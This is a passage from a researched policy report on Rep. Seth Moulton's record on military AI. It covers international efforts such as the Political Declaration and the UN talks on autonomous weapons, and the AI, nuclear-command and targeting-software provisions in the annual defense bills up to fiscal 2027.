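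Events in 2026 have also weakened Moulton's premise that the United States is more restrained than its rivals. In 2023 he told Fox News that he trusted America's position on keeping humans in charge, but not China's or Russia's. The letter he signed in March quotes Hegseth promising "No stupid rules of engagement" and Trump saying "I don't need international law." Fox News reported that later in 2026, when CNN asked Moulton whether Hegseth was guilty of war crimes over attacks on boats and their survivors, he answered "Absolutely." If he is right, civilians need binding rules more than he argued in 2023, but Washington is less likely to propose them.

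### What governments have agreed so far

The Political Declaration, a non-binding statement on military AI, is the closest thing Washington has produced to Moulton's proposal. The State Department launched it in February 2023, three months before his op-ed, yet it does not come up in his GBH, Politico or Cipher Brief interviews. He told Fox News that spring that "it doesn't feel like we're even working on" an international agreement. That was fair if he meant a treaty, but it overlooked the declaration, which was the government's main effort.

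Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Endorsers say they will keep their military AI within international law, test it, train the people who use it and be able to shut down systems that don't work as intended. An army could follow all of this and still install the drone update. But the declaration covers military AI in general, including targeting software like Maven as well as weapons. The United States has since become less enthusiastic. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a joint statement of principles.

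The UN talks are narrower and could lead to binding law. They take place in Geneva, under the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Many of the governments there favor prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and restricting the rest by target, area and duration. This approach would give Moulton's proposal much of the detail it lacks. But the group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. Its mandate called for a report to a review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

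The UN General Assembly can act by majority vote. In December 2025 more than 160 countries backed a resolution urging progress on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years.

Some governments and campaigners therefore want to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. They could then finish a treaty without the consent of the major military powers. Such a treaty might protect some civilians, but it would do little for Moulton's strategic aim, which depends on China and Russia accepting the same limits as the United States. None of the three has joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties.

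## What has Moulton done on AI in the annual defense bills?

Most of the provisions Moulton is known to have added to the annual defense bills do not concern AI. None of the provisions his office listed for fiscal 2024 or 2027 concerns AI or autonomous weapons. He was not the lead sponsor of any of the 320 amendments the Rules Committee allowed on the House floor in July 2026. Colleagues in both parties wrote the main proposals on human control of weapons.

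This evidence is incomplete because an NDAA doesn't show which members were behind its provisions, and a ranking member can settle wording with the chair in private before anyone votes. Moulton may have shaped AI text without public credit, most likely in the nuclear parts of the bill. But members usually advertise their successes, and his office's lists include items as modest as an $8 million increase for a laboratory, so they would probably have included a major AI provision.

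### What became of the task force's recommendations

The Future of Defense Task Force reported too late to have much effect on the fiscal 2021 act. Both chambers had passed their bills in July 2020, two months before the report, so only the negotiators could still change the text. The act still did a good deal on AI. It created a national program to coordinate civilian AI research, which came from a House Science Committee bill introduced that March. It also let the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. These measures fit the task force's first recommendation of faster adoption, but Congress would probably have passed them without the task force.

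The fiscal 2022 bill was the first that members could write after the report came out. The final act required the Pentagon to review where AI could help across its platforms and operations, and to set performance goals for adopting it. This is a milder version of the demand that every new program be "AI-ready", because the Pentagon chooses both the uses and the goals, and no program loses money for not adopting AI. The fiscal 2023 act added a five-year plan for using AI in cyber operations.

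The task force's toughest idea was to withhold money from a major weapons program until someone had evaluated an AI or autonomous alternative. Congress has not made that a general rule. In June 2026, the committee adopted a narrow version without debate, as part of a package of amendments. It directs the Air Force to plan competitive experiments with autonomous replacements for the A-10, an attack plane that first flew in 1972, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*. The amendment covers only this aircraft, which is near the end of its life, and doesn't make the plane's funding depend on the results.

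The treaty was harder to pursue in a defense bill, but Congress could have asked for a negotiating plan or applied the proposed rules to American forces first. Stephen Lynch, another Massachusetts Democrat, tried the second approach in June 2024. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36* (Lynch, 2024) proposed that the secretary of defense "shall adhere to the best practices" in the Political Declaration whenever the department used AI or autonomous technology.

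Lynch's one-sentence amendment would have turned a voluntary declaration into a legal duty, though only for the United States. It cites the declaration's first version, from February 2023, which called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The State Department dropped that line when it revised the text in November 2023, but the amendment might have written it into American law.

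The text names only Lynch, although other members can add their names to an amendment on the Rules Committee's list. Moulton would have had good reason to champion it, because he wanted the United States to lead on international rules and the amendment would have let American diplomats say that U.S. forces were already bound by some.

Moulton has shown he can get specific, binding text into law. The fiscal 2022 NDAA included his Brandon Act, named after a sailor who died by suicide. It lets service members confidentially ask a superior for a mental health evaluation, and the superior must then refer them for one. Moulton first introduced it as a standalone bill and kept pressing until it was included in the NDAA. He has proposed a Geneva Convention for AI in speeches, interviews and an op-ed, but it has no comparable text.

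### Fiscal 2024: the first chance after the op-ed

Moulton's op-ed comparing AI with nuclear weapons appeared in May 2023, about a month before the committee marked up the fiscal 2024 bill. When the final version passed that December, Office of Rep. Seth Moulton's *Moulton Votes to Pass FY2024 National Defense Authorization Act* (2023) listed five provisions of his:

- a ban on contractors selling the data they collect on service members
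- naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, on every base and ship
- more money for nuclear nonproliferation, reversing Republican cuts
- competitive bidding for part of a new Air Force radar system
- a report on how the Pentagon will retire old weapons that no longer meet its needs

The last of these has the clearest link to the task force, whose co-chairs expected to pay for new technology by retiring old weapons. Money now spent maintaining an aging ship could instead buy autonomous boats. But the provision required only a report, so the Pentagon could comply without retiring anything.

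Moulton voted against the House version in July 2023 and for the final act in December, and he did not cite AI as a reason for either vote. He objected to provisions that House Republicans had added, especially one that would have made it very hard for servicewomen to travel out of state for reproductive care. Negotiators removed that provision, and he called the final act imperfect but much improved.

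The AI measures in the act he voted for include a duty to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws in large AI models, and a study of the weaknesses of military AI. His office does not list any of them among his own provisions.

### Who decides on a nuclear launch?

Moulton's job as ranking member of the Strategic Forces subcommittee is most closely tied to AI in nuclear command. The most prominent proposal on that issue in 2023 came from Ed Markey, the senator Moulton later tried to unseat. That April, Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to bar federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select its target, without meaningful human control. Markey also offered the idea as an amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2024 defense bill. The funding ban did not become law.

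A year later, Congress took a softer approach in the fiscal 2025 act, declaring it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Markey's ban would have been much harder to evade than a statement of policy, because it is illegal for officials to spend money in a way Congress has forbidden.

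Both texts leave a large gap. Suppose software misreads satellite signals as 200 incoming missiles, and the president has ten minutes to respond. A launch would satisfy the policy, and probably Markey's ban, because a person would still give the order and other people would carry it out. Preventing such a launch depends on how the military tests its warning software and how well officers can question its output.

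Moulton's part in the fiscal 2025 policy is hard to establish. As the subcommittee's ranking member, he very likely saw and accepted the language, but he may not have written it.

The same act contains the reporting requirement on lethal autonomous weapons. Moulton's only connection to that requirement is his seat on one of the committees that receive the reports.

### Fiscal 2026: his colleagues asked the AI questions

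The House Armed Services Committee marked up its fiscal 2026 defense bill on July 15, 2025. One of that day's amendment packages, *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #4* (2025), contains three amendments from Moulton. One would stop the Pentagon from paying a company to intercept missiles as a subscription service, another calls for a strategy to strengthen deterrence with allies in the Indo-Pacific, and the third would change a deadline for a report and budget documents on missile defense.

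Two other Democrats used the same package to ask about AI. John Garamendi of California wanted a report on how AI in nuclear operations could affect escalation, which is directly related to the false-alarm problem. Sara Jacobs, also of California, wanted the Pentagon to explain how it had awarded a $200 million contract the day before for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The Pentagon gave such contracts to four companies that month, including Anthropic. The dispute over autonomous weapons seven months later grew out of the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic.

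Garamendi's amendment is the more telling comparison because Moulton, who was the senior Democrat on the nuclear subcommittee, could easily have asked for something similar. It was a request for information on a nuclear subject, mild enough to pass without a debate. In September 2025, Moulton voted against the bill on the House floor, where it passed 231–196, largely along party lines.

### Fiscal 2027: a no vote and six provisions

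The committee spent 14 hours marking up the bill on June 4, 2026, and covered more than 900 amendments. It approved the bill 44–12 around midnight. Moulton was one of the twelve Democrats who voted against it.

In *Moulton Votes No on NDAA Passage in House Armed Services Committee* (Office of Rep. Seth Moulton, 2026), Moulton objected to the size of the budget and to the war in Iran, and said a yes vote would signal "tacit support" for Pete Hegseth's leadership of the Pentagon. Three years after winning a report on retiring old weapons, he again complained that the budget paid for new technology without retiring the old, which he called "strategically stupid". The statement doesn't mention AI or autonomous weapons.

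The bill he opposed contains several of his own amendments. His office listed five, and Salem (2026), in *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi's and others*, reports a sixth:

| Moulton's amendment | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Iran war | Report on the cost of operations and of damage to US bases |
| Helicopter engine | Raise funding from $50 million to at least $100 million |
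| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Add $8 million |
| Fort Benning | Require the Army to restore the name Fort Moore |
| Indo-Pacific forces | Quarterly assessments of how operations elsewhere affect deterrence |
| Nuclear workforce | Briefing on the staff needed to develop weapons and modernize facilities |

All six amendments passed in en bloc packages. Winning amendments and then opposing the bill is not unusual, since the packages pass before the final vote and voting against the bill doesn't remove them. Lincoln Laboratory does AI research along with much other work, but the amendment's description doesn't set the money aside for AI.

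Moulton's support for the engine is in tension with his case against old platforms. The engine is meant for the Army's Black Hawk and Apache helicopters, both designed in the 1970s, and GE Aerospace works on it at a plant in Lynn, in Moulton's district. The Army expects to fly both helicopters for decades, so better engines are a reasonable purchase. Still, old platforms stay in defense budgets because each has a member of Congress with a good local reason to support it.

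### The committee's rule for targeting software

An AI provision in the same bill goes well beyond anything in Moulton's lists. It would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that helps people decide whom and what to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the text as covering systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. That includes software for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks.

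The committee's text would require guidelines for the Maven Smart System even if a person approves each strike, but the Pentagon would write them itself. It could require an officer to check the age of the data behind every target, which might have mattered at the school in Minab, or it could require only "appropriate" care.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who had questioned Moulton about the task force in 2020, called the provision a "big change". He argued that human planners check one another because they work in large groups with different expertise. Software may weigh the same factors, he said, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that such systems need congressional oversight but worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen the limits as the software improved.

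Moulton's no vote shouldn't count as opposition to this provision, because members vote on the whole bill and he voted no for other reasons. He can't cite the vote as support for the provision either. The text came from the draft for the cyber and technology subcommittee, which the Republican chair, Mike Rogers, and the senior Democrat, Adam Smith, released together in May. Rules on military AI could evidently get into a Republican-run bill, so being in the minority doesn't fully explain why Moulton's own lists contain none.

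### Human control on the House floor

Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, filed the most direct floor amendment on autonomous weapons. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Barrett, 2026) would have added to the permanent defense code a ban on such weapons using AI for "offensive lethal force" without appropriate levels of human judgment.

Barrett's amendment would have made human judgment a legal duty, but it was weaker than it sounds because it let the Pentagon define that duty. The amendment takes its standard and its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation". If the Pentagon rewrote the directive to cover fewer weapons, the law would cover fewer weapons too, without a vote in Congress.

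Ilhan Omar, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed a more modest amendment to the same print (Omar, 2026). It would have added one item to the existing reports on lethal autonomous weapons: an assessment of whether the Pentagon reviews and uses these weapons in a way that keeps human commanders responsible. The Rules Committee allowed 320 amendments, but neither hers nor Barrett's was among them.

The amendments that passed were mostly about adopting AI or defending against it, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Floor Amendment Tracker*. An amendment from Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, requires a strategy for adopting AI across the department and the defense industry, including the barriers to adoption. The task force had asked for a similar push six years earlier. An amendment from Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, requires a report on low-cost autonomy software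 for small drones, with attention to its targeting component. An oversight amendment from André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, requires public summaries of the Pentagon's semiannual reports on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The House adopted all three by voice vote.

Beyer, Barrett and colleagues (2026) introduced a stronger proposal, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, on July 16. That was less than a week before the House passed its defense bill, too late for this process. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the act would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. Missile defense would be exempt.

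The word "or" matters because it may make oversight alone enough. One officer could then watch forty drones attack targets they selected themselves and step in only when something looked wrong. If the law required approval, the officer would have to approve each attack. The rule on confirming targets is more concrete, but it depends on the second source being right. According to former officials, the outdated information at Minab originally came from people, so checking the target against the same old file would have confirmed the mistake.

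The bill is close to what Moulton said he wanted in 2023, when his first worry was AI that kills without a human decision. He was not one of its four original sponsors, who were Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. His absence is weak evidence about his views, since members can sign on later and he was six weeks from a Senate primary. But the bill went to the Armed Services Committee, where his support would have been useful. S. 4113, a Senate bill from the same year, doesn't show where he stood either, because House members can't cosponsor Senate bills.

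### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

On June 30, the House rejected the first rule for debating the bill by 198 votes to 224, and it accepted a second on July 21. It passed the bill the next day, 216–212, with six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans against, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The second rule also attached a Republican voter eligibility bill to the text sent to the Senate. This makes a final agreement harder because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to move a bill and Republicans have fewer.

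The Senate's bill had already stalled. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it 18–9 in June, but on July 14 a motion to begin moving it to the floor failed 50–46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Democrats were protesting the Iran war and the growth in defense spending. Legis1, which tracks legislation, found no further Senate action by September 1.

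Congress does not seem to have finished the bill as of early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was drafting its separate defense spending bill in mid-November, and its summary, *Defense, 2027*, ties the military pay raise to the Senate's unpassed defense bill, S. 4784. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted the defense bill an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, around November 14, so this one is late but not yet unusually late.

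If Congress does not finish the defense bill before its term ends on January 3, Moulton's six amendments would lapse, along with the committee's rule on targeting software. The next Congress would have to start again without him.
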